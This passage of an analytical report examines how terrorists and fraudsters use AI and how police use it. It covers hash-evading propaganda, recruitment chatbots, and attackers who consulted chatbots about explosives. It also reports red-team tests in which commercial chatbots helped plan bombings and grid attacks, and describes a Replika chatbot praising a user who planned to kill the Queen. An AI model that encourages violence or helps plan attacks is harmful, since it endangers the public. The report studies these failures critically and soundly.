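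Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-made propaganda has increased IS's audience, its recruitment or the number of people who turn to violence. They add that a small improvement could still be deadly, since a handful of new supporters is enough for an attack.

### How altered copies escape detection

Many platforms block known terrorist material by comparing hashes, short codes that software calculates from each file. If an upload's hash matches that of a known terrorist file, the platform can block the upload without anyone reviewing it again. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with governments and technology platforms, archives verified terrorist content and computes hashes for it.

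The simplest kind of hash changes completely if a single pixel does. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly, so software can use it to find near matches. For example, a platform might give each image a code of 64 ones and zeros and treat two images as the same if no more than 10 digits differ. Saving an image at lower quality might change 3 digits, and the platform would still catch it. A new background, a tighter crop and a different caption might together change 25, and the platform would miss it.

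Supporters were already making such changes by hand. Europol reports that users regularly edit official propaganda to spread it more widely, and that some prefer material made by other users because it is harder to detect and remove. In November 2025 Spanish police arrested a 31-year-old woman on suspicion of using official jihadist material in her own productions. Europol does not mention AI in connection with that case.

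AI reduces the work of making each altered version. If a supporter turns one video into 200 versions that are too different to match, moderators have to find 200 files instead of one. Matching can't detect an entirely new image, because there is no original to compare it with. Platforms can still use software that judges what a picture shows, reports from users, and signs that one person controls many accounts. These methods make more mistakes than matching does, particularly with news reports and research that contain the same images.

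### Recruitment and persuasion

Europol distinguishes between bots, which choose from a limited set of prepared answers, and chatbots, which use a language model to fit the answer to the question. It reports that extremists used both kinds to boost recruitment and spread propaganda, but does not say how many people they recruited this way. IS has used bots on the messaging app Telegram for years to pass on content and connect sympathisers. Many of these bots follow fixed rules and do not use AI.

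According to Adam, Muñoz González said that terrorist groups already use AI to target audiences online. Broekaert and Clarke treat most of this as still to come. They expect jihadists to start by adapting messages to different audiences, and later to use personal data to identify people who seem vulnerable. The two accounts are compatible if Muñoz González meant the first, simpler practice.

Experiments give some idea of how persuasive a recruiting chatbot could be. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate set topics online against another person or the language model GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, it raised the odds that participants would move towards its side by 81 per cent (plausible range 26 to 161 per cent) compared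 with a human opponent who had none. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a person when it didn't have the facts.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which personal facts mattered less. It tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to pack its replies with information, had a much larger effect. The most persuasive versions also made more false claims. If these results carry over to extremism, a group would gain more from training a model to persuade or having it give more information than from collecting personal facts about each target.

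Language models can also talk people out of beliefs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested a chatbot that discussed conspiracy theories with people who believed them. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Much extremist propaganda includes conspiracy theories, so language models could also help people who try to draw others out of extremist movements.

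None of these experiments measured radicalisation. Volunteers had a short conversation, mostly about ordinary political questions, and the researchers recorded changes of opinion on a scale. Someone who becomes a terrorist usually does so over months, often among friends or in an online group, and has to go from holding an opinion to being willing to kill, which very few people do. If a chatbot led one in a million users to violence, an experiment with 77,000 participants would have about a one in 13 chance of including such a person. Researchers therefore cannot rule out a rare but serious effect, and they could not ethically run an experiment to find it.

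Before a terrorist group tells a recruit anything important, it also has to make sure that the recruit is not a police officer or an informer. A persuasive chatbot could win a stranger's trust, as the one in the romance scam experiment did, but the group would still have to vet that person. This limits AI's value for organised cells. It matters much less for propaganda that urges people to attack on their own, since they don't have to join a group.

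### Chatbots that encourage an attacker

A chatbot can also encourage violence when no terrorist group is involved. In the best-documented case, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 and told police he had come to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot girlfriend he called Sarai on the companion app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. A British court sentenced him to nine years in 2023.

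The judge accepted that Chail was lonely, depressed and particularly vulnerable to this encouragement. But before he used the app, Chail had already applied for military and police jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The chatbot supported a plan he already had and may have made him more likely to carry it out.

Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has warned that chatbots could radicalise their users. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology, an academic research network, questioned how much evidence supported the warning, partly because such forecasts can shape policy. One case in which a chatbot encouraged a user shows that the danger exists, but not how common it is. That chatbot also used a much weaker model than those people talk to in 2026. Better models hold longer and more convincing conversations, but their makers have also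 trained them harder to discourage violence, so it is unclear whether the risk has risen or fallen.

More systematic tests are under way. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, dpsorg describes a benchmark that uses simulated users whose messages resemble those of people vulnerable to radicalisation, and scores how the chatbot responds over a whole conversation. This is better than asking one shocking question, because a chatbot can come to agree with a user gradually. The benchmark can show which chatbots encourage a simulated user, but not what a real person would do next.

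### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

A search engine leaves the user to judge and combine the pages it finds, while a chatbot can combine the material, explain technical text in plain words and answer follow-up questions. According to Broekaert and Clarke, the few IS supporters they saw discussing AI for attack planning mostly use it as other people do, to break complicated material into steps. This saves time, but it lowers the barrier to an attack only if the attacker could not have managed with a search engine.

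The first widely reported case came on 1 January 2025, when a serving American special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT for research, including on explosives, and the sheriff called it the first such case in the United States that he knew of. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had given information already public on the internet, along with warnings. The soldier had years of military training, so the case does not show AI making a novice dangerous. The FBI regarded the explosion as more a suicide than an act of terrorism.

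The FBI did call the next American case terrorism. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chatbot to research explosives, and they charged a second man with supplying him with chemicals. The chatbot may have sped up his research, but he still had to obtain the materials.

In April 2025 police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old inspired by IS on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, only ChatGPT conversations containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives. The chatbot's most visible effect in this case was to leave a written record for the police, which web searches can also do. According to Europol, two young men in Belgium who wanted to attack a prominent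 public figure were discovered in September 2025 through their internet searches about explosives.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record with an AI company. Users of IS's own chat server have noticed this and recommended such models for privacy. The loss of evidence could matter more to investigators than any difference in answer quality.

A deadlier case occurred in India. McElroy reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) that Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi. Unlike the Viennese teenager, the cell had a serious plan. The finding shows that its members asked for help, but not whether the answers made the bomb deadlier.

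The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research centre in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, according to its paper *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. In the most recent case the paper describes, police arrested a teenager in Montreal in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the planning, but most details remain secret.

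Broekaert and Clarke also mention the 2026 mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations, but Broekaert and Clarke judge that it failed to act on them properly. A conversation can be alarming without containing any practical help, so this case is more relevant to early warning than to how much a chatbot helps an attacker.

### Tests of what chatbots will answer

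Court cases reveal little about the answers attackers received from AI models, so some organisations have tested the models themselves. In a test published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist activity. According to the German broadcaster DW, 32 per cent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that open models complied with almost every request once their safety controls had been removed.

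The 32 per cent is a share of responses, but ICCT describes it as a third of the models giving useful help. The same percentage would result if every model helped with a third of the requests, or if a third of the models helped with everything and the rest with nothing. In the first case, an attacker could get some help from any of the models. In the second, the attacker would have to find the right ones, and pressure on a few companies might solve much of the problem.

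The testers asked each question only once. A real user can rephrase a question or try another model, so the test may understate what a persistent person could get. It may also overstate the danger, because grading a plan doesn't require carrying it out, and a plan that looks usable can fail when someone without experience tries it.

US federal investigators found similar weaknesses in the best-known commercial chatbots. Without revealing who they were, they got Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini to help plan an attack on the power grid and a mass-casualty bombing, Meyer reports in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026). Refusals do not stop everyone, even on services where the company can see the conversation.

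### Boko Haram's use of AI

The most detailed evidence on an organised group comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she found that both main factions used AI to get help with weapons, plan tactics, keep their operations secret and review missions afterwards. ADF Magazine reports that the factions had specialised units and internal training for using AI.

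This was a surprise. In 2021, *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a survey by two United Nations bodies, found no clear evidence that terrorist organisations were using AI directly. In June 2025, GNET (2025) still described its use by terrorist groups in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, and mentioned one Boko Haram faction, Islamic State West Africa Province, using it to edit videos and written messages. Researchers were likely to notice AI in propaganda first, whatever else the groups were doing with it, because groups publish their propaganda while the questions they type into a chatbot stay private.

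Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich why AI was attractive: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The remark bears on an old argument about what terrorists can learn from manuals. Researchers distinguish explicit knowledge, which can be written down, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Broekaert and Clarke give the example of IS's vehicle bombs, which became less effective towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the group's skilled engineers had died and its written instructions could not replace them.

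Unlike a manual, a chatbot can respond when a user describes a failure, but unlike an engineer, it cannot watch the user work or detect a mistake the user doesn't mention. Boko Haram's Islamic State faction showed the risk when it used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

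Juelich's study is strong evidence that the group used AI routinely, because members of both factions described similar uses. It is weaker evidence of how much AI helped, because twenty-seven former members cannot represent the whole organisation and may misjudge a new tool's effect. They had also left before she interviewed them in 2025 and 2026, so they described older models than those available now. Boko Haram had been making bombs and raiding towns long before chatbots existed, so it is hard to tell how many of its attacks would have failed without AI.

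Some interviewees said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Juelich takes this as a warning about chemical and biological weapons, but also writes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". Chemical and biological weapons require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so a group that uses AI to improve its raids may still be far from building one.

### The case for scepticism

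If AI had made terrorism much easier, one might expect more attacks or more sophisticated ones. Europol's figures for the EU show neither.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, including failed and foiled ones | 58 | 45 |
| Completed attacks | 34 | 22 |
| Deaths | 5 | 6 |
| Arrests for terrorist offences | 449 | 486 |

Stabbing was the most common method in 2025, with 15 of the 45 attacks, followed by bombing with 11 and arson with 7. Lone attackers carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, and nine of those 12 used a blade, which requires no technical advice. The method was similarly simple in the worst attack in the United States on the day of the Las Vegas explosion, when a man inspired by IS drove a rented truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had scouted the street with smart glasses, a new technology, but this did not depend on a chatbot.

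These figures do not rule out an effect from AI. The number of attacks also depends on police work, wars abroad and chance, and might have fallen further without AI. Chatbots can help an attacker choose a target or a time even when the weapon is a knife. Rising arrests could mean more plots, better detection or a greater willingness to prosecute people for propaganda.

The small number of known cases is also hard to interpret. There are probably more cases than researchers can count, because police keep many foiled plots secret and investigators do not always publish what they find on a suspect's phone. But attackers, like other people, also use chatbots for everyday questions. If 40 per cent of people of an attacker's age use one regularly, about four in ten attackers will have a chat history even if AI contributes nothing to terrorism. A rise in the number of attackers with chat histories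 is therefore partly due to the growing popularity of chatbots.

Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately worsens the likelier uses, such as propaganda and planning. That fits the European and American cases, in which attackers mostly used chatbots to do familiar tasks faster. Boko Haram's use of AI is the best evidence for a larger effect. An organisation with weapons, training camps and experienced fighters can test a chatbot's answers and correct them, while most lone attackers get only one attempt.

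## How much crime can be put down to AI

Cases and experiments show that criminals use AI and that it can help them, but not how much crime it accounts for. Interpol published two figures in 2026 that seem to answer this, but both come from narrower measurements than their wording suggests. The first is that fraud using AI is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, and the second is that AI enabled 55 per cent of reported cybercrime in Africa.

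### The 4.5 times figure

INTERPOL stated the ratio as a fact in its March 2026 press release. The report behind the release, *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026), gives it only as an estimate and cites one source for it, a January article by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments.

Chainalysis identified which of the scammers it already knew about had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* reports that operations with such a payment took in $3.2 million on average, against $719,000 for those without. The first amount is 4.45 times the second, so this is clearly where Interpol's figure comes from.

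Chainalysis measured revenue, though, while Interpol wrote of profit. The two ratios are equal only if both groups spend the same share of their revenue. If gangs without AI tools spend half of their revenue, for example, they keep about $360,000. If gangs with AI tools spend three quarters of theirs, because they have more staff and launderers to pay, they keep $800,000, or 2.2 times as much. If they spend only a quarter, they keep $2.4 million, or 6.7 times as much.

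Interpol also applied a finding about cryptocurrency scams to fraud in general. Cryptocurrency featured in 18 per cent of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and 54 per cent of reported losses, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is a large part of online crime, but frauds that use bank transfers or cash may work differently.

The most serious problem is that gangs chose for themselves whether to buy AI tools. Large gangs have more money for software and more staff to use it, so they probably buy more. This difference in buying could produce the ratio by itself. The table shows an invented set of gangs in which the tools make no difference to any gang's takings.

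| | Gangs that bought AI tools | Gangs that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Large gangs, taking $5 million each | 60 | 50 |
| Small gangs, taking $500,000 each | 40 | 950 |
| Average takings | $3.2 million | $725,000 |

Gangs that bought AI tools take in 4.4 times as much on average as those that didn't, but only because more than half of the large gangs bought tools, compared with 4 per cent of the small ones. The way Chainalysis finds AI users could add to the effect, because the company has more chances to spot a payment to an AI vendor from a gang that makes hundreds of payments than from one that makes ten.

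Other figures from the same comparison fit this explanation. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* reports that operations linked to AI vendors received 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the rest. ForkLog gives their daily revenue as $4,838 against $518, or roughly $138 per transfer for the AI-linked operations and $133 for the others. The AI-linked operations therefore received many more payments of about the same size.

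A gang would show this pattern if it had nine times the staff, or if it had the same staff but AI let each of them handle nine times as many victims. The Next Web concludes that the operations reached more people and persuaded a larger share of them to pay, but the second part doesn't follow, because nobody counted the people who were contacted and refused. Chainalysis wrote only that the figures "suggest" higher efficiency and "potentially broader victim reach".

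There is also an error in the other direction, because the group without AI payments almost certainly includes gangs that use AI. The workers at KK Park who used the free version of ChatGPT left no payment to trace, and a gang can buy a subscription with a bank card. If AI does raise takings, these hidden users raise that group's average and make the ratio too small. With errors in both directions, the comparison is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

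### The 55 per cent figure for Africa

The African figure comes from a survey of police and other authorities. INTERPOL sent questions to 49 member countries for its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) and received 36 replies. It asked how often cybercrime cases involved AI, and respondents could answer frequently, occasionally, rarely, never or not sure. The report's text presents the results as a share of cases, stating that 55 per cent involved AI, "47 per cent occasionally, 8 per cent frequently".

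Most likely, 20 of 36 countries replied that they saw AI in cybercrime at least occasionally. The word "occasionally" makes sense only as a country's answer about its cases as a whole, and the percentages match counts of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47 per cent and 3 of 36 is 8 per cent. The press release reported this as AI "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes", and Semafor's *AI boosting cybercrime in Africa, warns Interpol* (2026) repeated the figure as a share of crimes.

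The difference can be very large. Suppose "occasionally" means 5 per cent of a country's cases, "frequently" means 30 per cent, and the other 16 countries have none. If every country has the same number of cases, AI is involved in about 5 per cent of all cases, not 55. Nobody can work out the real share, because the answers give no percentages and countries may have understood the words differently.

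The police who answered may also have trouble recognising AI. In the same survey, 94 per cent of agencies said they lacked sufficient digital forensic tools, and only 22 per cent of forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. Interpol checked the survey against detection data from security companies. Those data help with ransomware or infected computers, which leave technical traces, but they can't show whether a fraudster wrote a message with a chatbot.

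The report presents the ransomware PromptLock as an emerging strain that uses AI to write its own code, but three pages later describes it as a concept that academics created. PromptLock is an example of what criminals could build, so it doesn't add to the count of crimes.

Reported cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million to $484 million between 2024 and 2025, and the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. In its report, Interpol attributes the increase mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen passwords and automated deception. Interpol cites Microsoft for the losses, and CIO Africa's *Microsoft's latest threat report puts Africa on high alert* traces both the loss and victim figures to the World Economic Forum.

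The figures closely match the results of two operations that Interpol coordinated. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) reports that Operation Serengeti, in September and October 2024, identified more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses. Serengeti 2.0, in the summer of 2025, involved nearly 88,000 victims, according to INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025), and $485 million in losses, according to CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa*. The doubling therefore probably reflects a difference in what police found in the two operations, not in how much crime took place in the two years.

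One case could explain the whole increase in losses and victims. Serengeti 2.0 broke up a network in Zambia that had taken $300 million from 60,000 people, and both figures are larger than the corresponding increase. Without that case, losses would have fallen by about 4 per cent and the number of victims by nearly a quarter.

### The Asian survey

Interpol made a similar change to the wording of the main finding from its June report on Asia and the South Pacific, although that finding is not about AI. More than half of the 18 countries that replied put cybercrime at 30 per cent of all recorded crime. The subheading of Interpol's announcement gave this as "over 30 per cent of all recorded crime across the region" (INTERPOL, 2026). The survey result does not show cybercrime's share of crime across the region, because it counts a small island state as much as a country with a hundred times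 as many offences.

Interpol did not name the countries, according to South China Morning Post's *In cyberfriendly Asia, online crime dominates underworld* (2026), so outsiders can't check the answers against national statistics. The data stop in March 2025, more than a year before publication, which is a long time for a claim about AI. The report describes AI-generated messages, voices and images in scams, but the published accounts of it include no figure for how many scams used them.

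### What victims tell the FBI

The FBI's figures are better in one respect, because they count individual complaints. In 2025 its complaint centre received 1,008,597 complaints, with total losses of $20.9 billion. It marked 22,364 (2.2 per cent) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent). "AI-related" is a descriptor that the FBI can attach to a complaint of any crime type. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025* notes that this was the first annual report to track AI separately, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

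The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,300 in the others. This gap, too, may have little to do with AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment scams. That is 71 per cent, compared with 41 per cent of all losses. Victims of investment scams, with or without AI, lost about $118,500 each on average, so any group of complaints with many of these scams will have a high average.

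The FBI acknowledged that the AI figures may be too low. Victims know whether they paid in cryptocurrency, but they see only the finished message, so they cannot tell whether a scammer used ChatGPT to translate their chat or software to pick them as a target. The listening experiments showed that cloned voices also fool many people. A fake video of a celebrity is easier to recognise afterwards, so complaints probably include the most visible uses of AI but miss the most common ones.

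SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) therefore calls the $893 million a minimum. That is probably right, but some complaints may mention AI when the criminals used none. Interpol's African report describes fraudsters who advertised fake AI trading platforms. A victim of such a scheme would naturally mention AI in a complaint, even though the trading software may never have existed. Other victims may blame a deepfake when the caller impersonated someone without AI.

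How far the true share exceeds 2.2 per cent depends on how often victims notice and report the use of AI. If they do so in one in ten cases involving AI, the true share is 22 per cent of complaints. At one in 25, it would be 55 per cent. Both rates are conceivable, and no measurement shows which is closer to the truth.

The Consumer Federation of America has published a larger estimate. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the group put losses from online crime in 2025, including those victims never reported, at $148.2 billion, and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Both figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the group appears to have multiplied the FBI's AI figure by the same factor as everything else. That leaves AI's share unchanged at 4.3 per cent. The adjustment accounts for victims who don't report crimes,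 but not for those who report them without knowing that AI was involved.

### Trends in national losses

If AI had caused a large wave of fraud, losses might be expected to grow faster once chatbots became popular. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. The FBI's totals are below.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
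| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses grew faster in percentage terms in 2021 and 2022, the two years before chatbots became widely used, than in any year since. In dollars, the two largest increases came in 2024 and 2025. The dollar figures support a large AI effect more than the percentages do, but both are weak evidence because the pandemic and the spread of cryptocurrency may have made 2021 and 2022 unusual.

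Figures from other countries do not settle how much crime is due to AI. Police in the City of London reported a 33 per cent annual rise in fraud losses, to about $3.5 billion, according to Interpol's fraud assessment. In Singapore, by Tan's count, losses fell in 2025 to S$913.1 million across 37,308 cases, although fraudsters there had the same tools. Singapore's police and banks may have got better at stopping payments, by enough to outweigh the help AI gave fraudsters, and national totals combine the two effects.

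Interpol's own alert figures have the same weakness. Fraud-related notices and diffusions, a less formal kind of alert, rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The fraud assessment uses this number in one place as a sign that police are cooperating better and in another of how bad the crisis is. It could be either, since members issue more alerts both when fraud rises and when they use the system more.

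Worldwide totals are less reliable still. The assessment puts global fraud losses in 2025 at $442 billion. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an anti-fraud association, and the fraud-detection company Feedzai made that estimate using a survey of adults. *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains the danger of such surveys. If one person in a survey of 1,000 reports a $50,000 loss because of an exaggeration or typing error, scaling the answers up to 200 million people adds $10 billion to the estimate. The $442 billion also covers all fraud, with no separate figure for AI.

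### From involvement to cause

Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would not show how much crime AI causes, since some of those crimes would have happened anyway. For losses, the part due to AI depends on two quantities:

share of losses due to AI = s × (1 − 1/r)

Here s is the share of all losses that comes from frauds involving AI, and r is the amount taken in those frauds divided by what the same criminals would have taken without AI. If a gang takes $450 with AI and would have taken $100 without it, r is 4.5, and AI accounts for $350 of the $450, or 78 per cent. If AI makes no difference to the amount taken, r is 1 and AI accounts for none of the losses, however many criminals use it.

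The next table applies the formula to the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing in 2025. The values for s are the FBI's 4.3 per cent and, as a high alternative, the 55 per cent from Africa, treated as if it were a share of losses. The values for r are Chainalysis's 4.5, treated as if AI had caused the whole difference, and a modest 1.2.

| Share of losses involving AI | AI raises takings 1.2 times | AI raises takings 4.5 times |
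|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | $0.15 billion (0.7%) | $0.7 billion (3.3%) |
| 55% | $1.9 billion (9%) | $8.9 billion (43%) |

The highest result is about 60 times the lowest. All four could be too high, because they assume that victims would otherwise have kept the money a gang takes with AI. Some might have lost it to another fraudster. If phishers compete for a limited pool of money, as Herley and Florêncio argue, then this does happen, though nobody knows how often.

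### What offenders write on forums

Researchers can also look at what offenders tell each other. The University of Cambridge's Cybercrime Centre collects posts from underground forums and chat channels where people trade hacking tools and advice. In *Cybercrime Is (Often) Boring* (2020), Collier, Clayton and colleagues used such posts and interviews to study the people who run criminal services, such as booters, which knock websites offline for a fee. Much of the work was tedious, such as keeping servers running and answering customers' complaints. The customers needed hardly any skill because they bought the attacks ready-made.

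The study came out before ChatGPT, so it can't measure what AI has changed. But it gives a reason to doubt that AI has opened cybercrime to large numbers of beginners, since they could already buy what they couldn't make. On this view, AI helps newcomers only to the extent that it improves on cheap criminal services, and that improvement may be small. AI could also take over some of the tedious work of maintaining these services, which would help the already experienced people who sell them.

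Forum posts have an advantage over surveys of police because they show, in offenders' own words, what they asked for before and after a new tool appeared. But people talk about many tools they never use. Tan reports that discussions of deepfakes on criminal forums and Telegram channels popular in Southeast Asia rose by 600 per cent between February and June 2024. Some of these posts may have been advertisements or idle curiosity, and if there were only a handful to begin with, seven times as many is still a small number. Interpol's fraud assessment describes dark web sellers who offer kits of fake identities with cloned voices. These offers show that the tools are for sale, but not how many people buy them or whether they work.

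The main objection to forum research is that it misses organised groups. A scam centre manager trains staff on site and has no reason to ask strangers online for advice. All 34 insiders researchers questioned about AI in scam centres used ChatGPT in their daily work, and a study of forums could easily have missed them all. Boko Haram's units did not post their questions in public either. Interpol rates the people behind financial fraud as highly organised and skilled. If it is right, forums reveal least about the gangs that take the most money.

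A lack of enthusiasm for AI on forums is therefore decent evidence about hobbyists and small sellers, but weak evidence about large syndicates. The interviews do cover the syndicates, but only through people who got out or agreed to talk.

### What a sound estimate would need

Police forces would first have to agree on which crimes to count as involving AI. If they count any use of AI, the figure will soon include nearly all fraud, because AI is built into ordinary phones, search engines and translation apps. A more useful record would show which task AI did and whether the offender could have managed without it. Police could then distinguish a fraudster who used AI to correct spelling from one who used it to hold a month of conversations in a language they cannot speak.

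The evidence should come from offenders' devices rather than victims' impressions. Investigators could take a random sample of fraud cases in which police seized phones or computers, and search each device for chat histories, face-replacement software and payments to AI companies. With 400 cases, the measured share involving AI would usually be within five percentage points of the true share for cases of that kind. The sample would leave out criminals whom police never catch, and they may use AI more skilfully. Deleted chats would also lower the count. The work requires forensic tools and trained staff, which most of the African agencies in Interpol's survey lack.

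Researchers need to compare similar groups with and without AI to learn what it adds. Scam centres may offer the best chance to do this, because some of their software records how much each worker brings in. Suppose one team's monthly takings rise from $100,000 to $180,000 after it gets an AI tool, while a similar team without the tool goes from $100,000 to $140,000 over the same period. The tool then accounts for about $40,000 of the first team's $80,000 rise. The comparison works only if managers did not give the tool to a team that was already improving faster.

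Chainalysis could try a rough version of this with the data it already has. Because blockchain payments are dated, it could compare each operation's takings before and after its first payment to an AI vendor, then compare that change with the change at operations that were just as large beforehand but made no such payment. This would show how much of the 4.5 figure remains when operations of the same size are compared, although the group without payments could still include hidden users of free chatbots.

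## How police use AI against scams and terrorism

The December briefing gave two examples of police AI: Hong Kong's search for phishing sites and the search of jihadist propaganda for known faces. In both, software sorts through a large amount of material and gives officers a much shorter list to check. Mistakes matter far more in the search for faces because that list consists of people.

### Project RAPID and Operation Rapidstrike

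Hong Kong police used to find the websites behind a phishing campaign by following up individual reports. Horest Au Yeung, a cybercrime officer in the force, told INTERPOL that with Project RAPID, a single web address from a member of the public can start a much wider search. The software helps check whether the address belongs to a scam, then looks for sites that have a similar design, run on the same server or appeared at about the same time. Officers then ask internet service providers to take these sites down.

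None of these clues proves fraud. A fake bank page looks like both other fakes and the bank's real page. One server can host hundreds of unrelated websites, and many legitimate sites go online every day. The clues are much stronger together, such as when a two-day-old copy of a bank's login page shares a server with three other copies. If a provider removes a legitimate shop's site by mistake, the owner loses some sales, but the provider can restore the site.

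Removing a phishing site quickly matters because the site makes money only while it is online. Suppose a site costs $10 to set up and brings in $2 an hour. The fraudster makes a profit of $86 if it stays up for two days, but loses $2 if the provider removes it after four hours. A fraudster with 50 such sites would lose $100 instead of making $4,300 if providers found the related sites and removed them all that quickly. But AI also makes replacement sites cheaper to build. If a site costs only $1, providers have to remove it within half an hour to prevent a profit.

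Operation Rapidstrike extends the method to other countries. Hong Kong police send RAPID's data to Interpol's Cybercrime Intelligence Unit, which analyses it and writes Cyber Activity Reports. Interpol sends these reports to member countries where similar threats have appeared or may be emerging. It may later extend the approach to other regions.

Jetton said the operation had helped block phishing and fake websites, according to Legal Daily. The published accounts do not include the number of sites providers removed, the speed of removal or the number of legitimate sites among them. The method is promising, but its effect on fraud is unknown. The problem is large. In another operation, police in Macau identified more than 33,000 phishing and fraudulent sites, including fake casinos and copies of bank and government pages, according to Interpol's *45,000 malicious IP addresses taken down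 in international cyber operation*.

Police could also use AI to deceive criminals. Pei Ling Li, who heads strategy and outreach in Interpol's cybercrime directorate, said officers could lure them with social engineering, as long as they work within a strict legal framework. The systems that pose as scam victims to collect evidence show how this might work.

### Operation Shams II

The counter-terrorism operation took place in Tunis from 1 to 5 June 2026. Interpol's *Counter-terrorism operation leverages artificial intelligence to identify 126 terrorism suspects* (2026) reports that 28 officers and experts took part. Lucas's *Interpol usa IA para identificar 126 suspeitos de terrorismo em operação inédita* (2026) reports that they came from Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Iraq, Kenya, Malaysia, Nigeria, the Philippines, Qatar, Tajikistan, Tunisia and Uzbekistan.

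The officers extracted 108,076 images of faces from videos and pictures that jihadist groups had published. AI agents and scripts written by AI removed duplicates and poor-quality images, which left 6,362. The officers then began running these through Interpol's Facial Recognition System, which dates from 2016, according to PCWPlus' *Az Interpol AI segítségével azonosított be 126 terroristát*. Iraq's national central bureau supplied hundreds more images from its records on terrorism suspects.

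By September, this work had identified 126 people. News reports variously called them terrorists, suspects and people involved in terrorist activity. Interpol called them "terrorism suspects" in the headline of its release and "Foreign Terrorist Fighters" further down. The United Nations Security Council uses the second term for people who travel abroad to take part in terrorism or to train for it. A face match cannot establish that someone did this. "Suspects" is the safer word, since the release does not report that courts had convicted the 126.

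The 126 people identified were probably not newly discovered terrorists, because face recognition can find only people whose pictures are already in the records it searches. Interpol expects the matches to add to existing intelligence, such as where suspects might be and whom they know. Participating countries were already using leads from the operation in court proceedings, including a case against two detained suspects.

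The roughly 6,000 images that Muñoz González mentioned in December are those that were clear enough to search with. Some may show hostages, prisoners or passers-by rather than terrorists, since they also appear in jihadist propaganda.

According to Legal Daily, police are still investigating the extremist group whose plan to attack a school in Southeast Asia was discovered during the operation. This may explain why September's reports do not mention the case. The December account does not explain how officers found the group. A face match can identify someone but cannot show what they are planning, so officers must have had other evidence, such as messages or an informant.

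Other parts of the operation could also have produced such leads. Lucas reports that investigators traced cryptocurrency payments and sent a virtual-asset company three urgent requests for customer data. They also met online games industry representatives to discuss how extremists radicalise young players and how companies could share information with the police.

### How software sorts and matches faces

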